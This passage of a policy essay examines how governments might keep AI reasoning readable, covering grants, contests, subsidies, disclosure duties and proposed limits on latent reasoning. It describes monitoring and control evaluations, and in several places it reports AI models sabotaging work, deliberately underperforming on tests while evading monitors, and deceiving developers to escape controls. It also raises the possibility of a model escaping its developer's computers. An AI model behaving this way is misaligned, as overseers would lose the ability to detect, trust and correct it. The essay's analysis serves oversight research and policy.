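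The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computers in Canada, supplied in partnership with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) quotes Solomon describing the grant as support for "homegrown innovation" and for AI built "on Canadian terms". The grant is therefore meant to serve both safety and national advantage, which are compatible for now but could conflict. If the safest use of Scientist AI were to give it to American companies to check their agents, Canada might gain less of the industry it hopes for.

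LawZero became a non-profit partly to protect its research from market and government pressure, but two governments are now likely to be its largest funders. They have not had to choose among finished designs, because none exists at full scale. The grant will let LawZero test whether a method supported mostly by theory works with large neural networks. Donors alone might never have paid for that much computing.

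Like the EU's funding of the Human Brain Project, the grant gives a large sum to one famous scientist's vision. Unlike that project's goal, LawZero's can be useful before it is complete. Its researchers can test an early version as a monitor for existing AI agents and count how many harmful actions it catches. Each year the governments could compare it with cheaper monitors built from ordinary models. If it does no better, they will have a reason to stop funding it, although by then a Berlin office and a Canadian computing centre will have supporters who may oppose that.

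Canada's earlier success in AI, through CIFAR's programme on neural computation, cost much less. But CIFAR paid mainly for people to meet, while LawZero needs expensive computers to test its ideas at a realistic scale. The same C$300 million could have supported dozens of smaller groups with different approaches to safe AI, but none of them could have trained a large model.

### Germany's contest for a new architecture

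Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is looking for new architectures for a different reason. It wants at least three European companies that can compete with the world's leading AI laboratories, and thinks Europe will stay behind by copying them. SPRIND's *The Vision* (2026), which opened the Next Frontier AI Challenge in May, invited new architectures, training methods and multi-agent systems, and ruled out incremental improvements to existing designs. This is close to an open call, since officials excluded the current path but did not specify a replacement.

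The contest lasts 24 months and has three stages:

| Stage | Teams | Maximum for each team | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
| 2 | Up to 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| 3 | Up to 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |

A jury of researchers, investors and people who have worked at leading AI companies decides which of the ten teams continue. Supporting all ten to the end would cost €265 million, more than twice as much as narrowing the field in stages. This staged approach is close to what Nelson recommended.

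The agency announced its ten teams in July 2026. Three are from Germany, two each from Britain, France and Switzerland, and one from Italy. SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026) describes some teams working on AI for robots or on models that process live measurements from machines. Others want to build systems that keep learning from every interaction, or to train networks on the internal weights of other networks instead of on text. This variety is valuable because one mistaken assumption is unlikely to make all ten fail.

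The teams had to promise at least a tenfold improvement on some important measure. SPRIND's examples are data requirements, energy use and the ability to learn continuously, none of which concerns whether people can understand or control the system. A team could perhaps have offered a tenfold gain in interpretability, but it would have had to persuade the jury that such a gain could be measured. The contest therefore gives teams little reason to favour an interpretable design over an opaque one that needs less data.

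Some of the work could even make AI harder to control. Engineers can test a fixed model before release, but one that keeps learning may behave differently a month later. A more efficient architecture might also reason without writing its reasoning out as text. SPRIND could reduce this risk with little extra effort, since its jury already reviews every team between stages and could ask how people would monitor and correct each system.

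Two years is a short time to judge a technological path. Neural networks would have failed such a review in 1992, when the computers and data they needed did not exist. The prize money is also too small to build a leading model, so SPRIND plans to help the three winners raise up to €1 billion each from public and private investors in 2028. Those investors will then largely decide which path survives, and they are likely to look first for products that can make money.

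### China's several routes to general AI

China supports alternatives on a larger scale. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a 2025 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a state-driven plan to pursue several routes to general AI, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. China funds both large language models and designs that imitate the brain more closely. CSET contrasts this with the United States and Europe, where large companies lead and have concentrated on language models. It argues that Western developers may struggle to switch if those models stop improving.

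China's 2017 national AI plan included brain-inspired computing among its priorities for basic research, and the country's brain research programme, which began in 2021, also covers it. One brain-inspired design is the spiking neural network. An artificial neuron in an ordinary network passes on a number every time the network runs, but a spiking neuron sends a pulse only when its inputs add up to a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the neuron receives 0.4 at each step, its total reaches 1.2 on the third step, so it sends a pulse and starts again. Neurons use little energy between pulses on suitable chips.

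In 2025 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, two language models that use this kind of signalling and were trained on Chinese chips. They built the smaller one by converting an existing transformer from Alibaba. Much of its knowledge therefore came from a model with the dominant architecture, which made it cheaper to develop than a competitor built from scratch.

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with state support, takes a different approach. Its director, Zhu Songchun, argues that AI should learn from small amounts of data and have its own values and understanding of cause and effect. In 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, a simulated child that sets itself tasks in a virtual home.

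CSET drew on scientists' public statements, their research and government announcements. These sources are good evidence that China is exploring several paths, but weaker evidence of how much it spends on each. Scientists seeking state funding for alternatives also have a reason to stress the faults of language models. China's best-known AI systems, such as DeepSeek's, are still large language models built by private companies.

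The latest five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, does not obviously change this balance. The Communist Party's recommendations for it, published in October 2025, call for the use of AI throughout the economy. They list brain–computer interfaces and embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines, among the industries of the future. Companies in both industries could use several kinds of AI. A brain–computer interface, for example, connects a person's brain to a device and need not contain a brain-inspired network.

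The government also sponsors research on giving AI values. According to CSET, this research aims to guide systems that learn for themselves, keep them safe, and make them reflect the needs of the people and the state. A system trained this way might reliably obey the government even if no one could explain its decisions.

CSET recommends that the US government support alternative routes to general AI as well. That would be sensible insurance in case language models fail, but it would not necessarily make AI safer. The pulses in a spiking network are no easier for people to read than the numbers in a transformer. If a brain-inspired system could reason well without writing out its steps, people would lose one of the few ways they now have to check what an advanced model is doing.

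## Which policy levers could work on AI architectures?

If readable AI designs become more expensive than the alternatives, binding rules are the lever most likely to keep companies using them. A rule applies to every developer that sells in a market, and developers and their customers pay for it. A subsidy large enough to have the same effect could cost billions of dollars a year per developer. Testing and disclosure requirements cannot stop a company from changing its design, but they can provide the measurements that a rule depends on. Safety researchers disagree about whether such a rule should ban a type of architecture or require monitors to catch misconduct.

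| Lever | Closest precedent | What decided the outcome | Position in AI today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Fifth Generation project | Ordinary computers improved faster | General models are improving fast too |
| Shared tests and prizes | DARPA's speech tests | Every team wanted the best score | Companies compete on other scores |
| Public purchasing | Orange Book and Ada | The military was too small a customer | Governments are small customers |
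| Disclosure duties | EPA hearings on catalysts | Officials could question every carmaker | Companies choose what to reveal about architecture |
| Agreements | GSM | Each network gained when others joined | A company could gain by leaving |
| Binding rules | Limits on car exhaust | Officials could measure exhaust and cover every seller | Measurement is only partly ready |

### Research grants

In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Carchidi (2026) asks the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. The National Science Foundation would also spend $80 million to $100 million on an institute for one application. Carchidi wants AI that can be used where a failure could hurt people. Such a system has to be accurate and give the same answer every time it gets the same input, and Carchidi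 argues that language models cannot guarantee either.

This plan has some advantages over MITI's. It backs a broad family of designs, includes research on how to measure them, and has likely customers in industries that need guarantees. But general models could still overtake the new systems, as ARIA feared would happen to its specialised model. Even if the plan succeeded, companies could keep building opaque models for everyone else.

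A grant may achieve more if it pays for something developers can add to their existing models, as carmakers added catalysts to existing engines. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. This is measured by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer. If reading it narrows eight equally likely answers to two equally likely ones, uncertainty falls by 2 bits, from 3 to 1.

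In tests on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, this method improved monitoring every time. These were test models with known defects, so it may work less well on a leading model. But it needs no new architecture, and a government could fund larger trials for far less than it would cost to build a rival to the leading models.

### What would a subsidy cost?

A research grant does not cover the extra cost of running a readable design year after year. Suppose a developer would spend $30 billion a year on computing with the cheapest design. That figure is illustrative, but the largest AI companies now have enough revenue to support it. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026.

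| Extra cost of the readable design | Yearly subsidy for one developer | Yearly subsidy for five such developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $300 million | $1.5 billion |
| 10% | $3 billion | $15 billion |
| 50% | $15 billion | $75 billion |

Carchidi's research programme would cost $300 million a year, enough to cover one developer at 1 per cent. At 10 per cent, the whole C$300 million that Canada and Germany have promised LawZero would last the developer less than a month, and the roughly €62 million a year that Germany spends on its contest for new architectures would last about a week and a half.

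The government could pay somewhat less, because developers benefit from being able to monitor their own models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors Astra whenever outside customers have it use tools, at "significant compute cost". If readable reasoning were worth $500 million a year to the developer in the example, the developer would need no subsidy at 1 per cent, $2.5 billion at 10 per cent and $14.5 billion at 50 per cent.

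But officials would not know either number. Developers would have a reason to exaggerate the cost of keeping their models readable, and nobody could check their claims until someone had built a comparable latent model. The subsidy would also have to grow as latent designs improved, as it does in Arthur's model. If a latent model could do the same work with a tenth of the computing, the subsidy for one developer would reach $270 billion a year. A subsidy is therefore affordable mainly when the extra cost is close to 1 per cent, but at that level a company may not need one.

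### Shared tests and prizes

A public test could score how easily people can monitor each model. Tests such as SHADE-Arena and Linux Arena already give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, such as repairing a website while secretly copying its users' passwords. A second AI system monitors the model, and testers count how often the model completes the side task without being caught.

DARPA's speech teams cared about the score because their goal was to recognise speech. AI companies compete mainly on what their models can do, so a bad monitorability score would matter only if customers, investors or regulators cared about it. Unlike speech recognisers, AI models can also try to fool their examiners. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and the company's internal monitors sometimes missed sabotage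 it carried out.

A government could instead offer a prize for a model that is both capable and easy to monitor. Entrants could choose their own method, but the money would be a weak incentive for a leading developer. If a developer spends $30 billion a year on computing, a $100 million prize would pay for little more than a day of it. Prizes are more likely to attract universities and start-ups.

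### Public purchasing

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The full amount, if paid in one year, would be about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2026. A customer that provides so little of a company's revenue can't easily persuade it to change the design of its main product.

Governments have one advantage they lacked in the 1980s. Training a leading model costs so much that a company would rather sell the government its ordinary model than build a special one. If the company agreed to keep that model's reasoning readable, all its customers might benefit. But it could also keep selling officials an older, readable model while its other customers moved to newer ones. Governments would have more influence if they agreed on a common requirement, especially if banks and hospitals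 adopted it too.

### Disclosure duties

Before the EPA could set sensible exhaust limits, it had to find out what carmakers' catalysts could do. Officials are in a similar position with AI. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who asked whether Astra's depth was a "dial" that OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up, a question only OpenAI could answer. A useful disclosure would therefore include both the depth at which the company runs a model today and the greatest depth at which the model can work well.

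Redwood Research also suggests comparing how well a model solves problems without written reasoning with how well it performs overall. Suppose the score without written reasoning has usually risen by 3 points for every 10-point rise in the overall score. If a new architecture raises the overall score by 10 points and the score without written reasoning by 8, the company has probably moved more of the model's reasoning out of the written text. This test could reveal a change even if the company disclosed nothing about the architecture.

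Companies object that outside checks threaten their trade secrets. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, raises this objection to audits and data sharing in a federal bill. The objection is weaker when a company publishes only a depth figure or a pair of test scores, because rivals would learn little from them about how to copy the design. Outside auditors could check the figures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

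But disclosure may not change what companies do. On the day OpenAI released Astra, it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Agreements between companies or states

The operators that promised to build GSM networks had good reason to keep their word, because each network became more useful as others joined. But if latent reasoning is cheaper, companies would have a reason to break an agreement to keep reasoning readable, because the first to do so would gain customers. The Frontier Model Forum's recommendation does not cover that case.

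Such an agreement could still last for a while if the extra cost were small and each company could check on the others. Outsiders can inspect the architecture of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, but for closed models they would need auditors or employees willing to report violations. Companies might also need assurance that competition law allowed the agreement. The 1969 US settlement that stopped carmakers from sharing research on emission controls shows that competition law can hinder safer designs.

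A treaty could bind developers in several countries, but each government would have to let foreigners verify what its companies were training. States that regard AI as a source of military advantage are unlikely to accept that unless they come to fear uncontrolled AI more than losing that advantage.

### Binding rules

A rule to preserve readable reasoning would start from a better position than the 1970 exhaust limit did. No car could then meet that limit, whereas leading models already do much of their reasoning in words.

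The extra cost may also be small at present. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* surveys research on looped models. One model ran its layers up to 64 times, but the largest in the survey, with 20 billion parameters, runs them only twice. Its developers' results suggest that a few loops use computing power more efficiently than many. If this is also true of leading models, a ban on deep looping would cost companies little today. The cost could rise quickly if someone found a better way to train models with many loops.

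Covering every relevant model is harder. A rule can apply to foreign companies that sell in a country, as the exhaust limit applied to Volvo and Honda. But cars pollute mainly after they are sold, while an AI company can use an unreleased model in its own research. That model could sabotage the research or escape from the company's computers, and a rule that applied only to sales would miss it. An AI rule would also have to cover internal use, which officials cannot observe by buying the product and testing it.

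### Should the rule name a design or a result?

A policy can require a specific design, as the Pentagon's Ada requirement did, or a result, as the exhaust limit did. Researchers have proposed both kinds of policy for latent reasoning, which many of them call neuralese.

The 2026 discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* first proposes a result rule. Companies would agree to use a model internally only if it could not complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it. The monitor could use any technique the company uses in practice, including methods that interpret the model's internal numbers. A company whose model failed could improve the monitor or reverse the change that made the model harder to read. The rule would give people who believe latent reasoning can be monitored safely a chance to prove it.

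Such a rule has to set a pass mark, and the pass mark determines how much testing is necessary. Suppose monitors must catch 99 per cent of sabotage attempts. If a monitor catches exactly 99 per cent, its chance of catching 300 attempts in a row is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Testers would therefore need about 300 attempts without a miss to be 95 per cent confident that the monitor met the standard. The rule would also have to limit false alarms, because a monitor that flags everything catches every attempt. If a company's agents perform a million tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, someone has to review about 10,000 alerts a day.

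The original proposal acknowledges that its trickiest question is probably how much testers should help the model to cheat. Redwood Research describes four levels of help. Testers could ask the model to avoid detection, search for a prompt that makes it better at this, train it briefly in evasion, or train it heavily. The same model might pass at the first level and fail at the last.

One reply in the discussion argues that companies would have these disputes at the worst possible time. By the time the tests begin, hundreds of people may have worked on the model and the company will be eager to use it. Retraining the model with another architecture would be extremely expensive, so the company would probably make a small adjustment and declare the problem solved. The reply adds that tests cover only the kinds of misconduct testers already know about, while someone reading a chain of thought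 may notice something unexpected.

The proposal's answer is that a new technique is easier to stop once there is evidence of harm. But the evidence may come late. Suppose ordinary and latent models can both do one-minute tasks without written reasoning at first, and that with each generation the task length grows by half for ordinary models and doubles for latent ones. After one generation the figures are 1.5 and 2 minutes, a difference that testers could easily miss. After four they are about 5 and 16 minutes, and by then the company may have built its software, chips and training methods around the latent design.

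Officials could apply a design rule before training begins. One participant in the discussion notes that mathematicians can precisely define architectures with unlimited serial depth, so a ban on those is feasible. It is much harder to set a limit for architectures with finite serial depth. The researcher Fabien Roger proposed a threshold of 100,000 serial operations between readable points. He counted about 400 operations in one pass through GPT-3, so that model could loop 250 times and still comply. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, reports that experts on circuit complexity think a limit has to be very low to achieve much.

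The law would also need a standard way of counting. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' upper limit for the smallest Gemma 3 model is more than ten times Roger's figure for GPT-3, though GPT-3 is far larger. Small differences in depth might matter. In one set of experiments on ordinary models, 30 per cent more layers doubled the length of task a model could do without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would lengthen it about sixfold. The experiments had several weaknesses, and repeating old layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

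A design rule can become outdated. Ada, for example, was a sensible choice that became a burden when the rest of the industry moved on. A rule on AI architectures will ban designs that have become safe if researchers learn to read internal numbers reliably. It will also permit designs that have become dangerous if ordinary models keep getting better at silent reasoning, as Pachocki and colleagues expect.

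The two kinds of rule could work together, as one participant suggested. A government might limit depth but let a developer exceed the limit if it first used smaller models to show an outside evaluator that monitors still worked. The developer would have to do this before paying for the largest training run. Results from small models may not hold for large ones, so the finished model would need testing too. A limit that expired after two years unless lawmakers renewed it would be less likely to remain in force after it was no longer needed.

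### Which laws could carry such a duty?

The EU's AI Act mentions architecture only as something developers must describe. A company that offers a general-purpose model has to document its architecture and number of parameters, and regulators can request that documentation. The Act does not ban a design on the grounds that people cannot read its reasoning. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and they can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they do. Constantin reports that developers who follow the code submit the monitorability report that Korbak and colleagues requested to the EU's AI Office. The office could ask for opaque serial depth in the same report without new legislation, although a binding limit on that depth would probably need a firmer legal basis.

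California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model in internal use gets around human oversight. A company's policy on latent reasoning would fit into that plan. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also count it as a safety incident, in some cases, when a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. But a company can report only the deception it notices, and latent reasoning would make it harder to notice. A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, leaves out this kind of incident.

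Neither state law specifies which architecture developers must use. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, so the easiest change would be to specify what those frameworks must say about monitorability. This would still only require disclosure, without limiting which architectures developers could use.

Three bills before Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release.

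As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the bills names an architecture. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to allowing a rule on one, because it would let officials limit "inputs to the development of frontier models" and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". A regulator could argue that people cannot oversee a model whose reasoning nobody can read, but a company might challenge that interpretation in court. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into force, long enough for companies to commit to a new design.

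The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Liability works like a result rule, but it sets no standard that a model must pass. A developer that now bears only a small share of the cost of accidents would bear more of it, which would give it more reason to keep its models readable. Courts would still need to establish what a model did and why, which is harder if the model leaves no readable record. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

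### Can officials know which path is safe?

MITI's experience suggests that officials are poor judges of unsettled engineering questions. A rule to keep AI reasoning readable would require less technical judgment from them than MITI's choice did, because it would preserve a feature of systems that already work. Officials would need to know only that people can currently learn more from a model's written reasoning than from its internal numbers.

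OpenAI's staff have replied to critics that monitoring chains of thought was never a perfect or permanent solution, and that researchers should work on reading models' internal states directly. *What is neuralese?*, an essay that calls for regulation, accepts this but argues that companies should not discard a working safeguard before they have a replacement. It makes a comparison with hiring for a sensitive job, where a brain scan might one day reveal more than an interview, but no employer would stop interviewing candidates because of that possibility.

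The objection is stronger against a permanent rule, because officials may keep defending a path after a better one appears, as European officials did with HD-MAC. A temporary ban on latent reasoning could also be dangerous when it ended. If companies suddenly applied years of accumulated computing power to designs nobody had tested at scale, their models' abilities might jump. Allowing research on small latent models during the ban would reduce that danger.

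### Would rivals abroad take the other path?

How much a country can give up for safety depends partly on the size of its lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each leading open-weight model lags by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average lag since January at four months.

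These figures compare open models with closed ones, so they are only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. Companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Still, American developers seem to be only months ahead.

We can compare that lead with the delay a rule might cause. Suppose a developer's effective computing power, counting better methods as well as more chips, doubles every six months. If a readable design needs a fraction c more computing, the developer reaches any given level of performance late by

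6 months × log₂(1 + c)

If the readable design needs 1 per cent more computing, the delay is less than three days. At 10 per cent it is about 25 days, and at 50 per cent it is 107 days, which is longer than Kimi's lag. If the design needed ten times as much computing, the delay would be about 20 months. The objection therefore goes from weak to very strong as the extra computing needed for readable reasoning increases.

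A country can protect its own market by applying the rule to imports, but it cannot control what foreign armies or laboratories use. Open models would give it some warning, because anyone can examine their architecture. The open models in Redwood Research's survey had not yet moved to long latent reasoning. China's government has its own reasons to want AI it can monitor, though it might rely on other methods.

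### Will incumbents write the rules?

The largest AI companies have the most to gain from shaping a rule, and they know far more about their models than officials do. ESPRIT shows the danger, because mainframe makers helped design the programme and it then propped them up. An AI company could lobby for a depth limit just above the depth of its own models, which would burden competitors that use different designs but require no change to its own.

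AI companies are already trying to influence the law. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could create legal obstacles to stopping the release of a dangerous model. Here the incumbent seems to have wanted a weak rule rather than one that would shut out competitors.

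In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups urged the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards, and to require independent audits. Officials would still need the companies' evidence, as the EPA did in 1973, but they could question several companies with reasons to contradict one another. The carmakers' disagreement about catalysts gave Ruckelshaus information that a single company might have hidden.

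Even a fair rule can favour large companies, because testing has fixed costs. A $5 million evaluation is less than 0.02 per cent of a $30 billion computing budget but 10 per cent of a start-up's $50 million budget. Lawmakers can exempt small developers from testing or pay for their tests. The state laws exempt small developers from many duties. An exemption should depend on what a model can do as well as on the company's revenue, since a small company could be the first to make latent reasoning work well.
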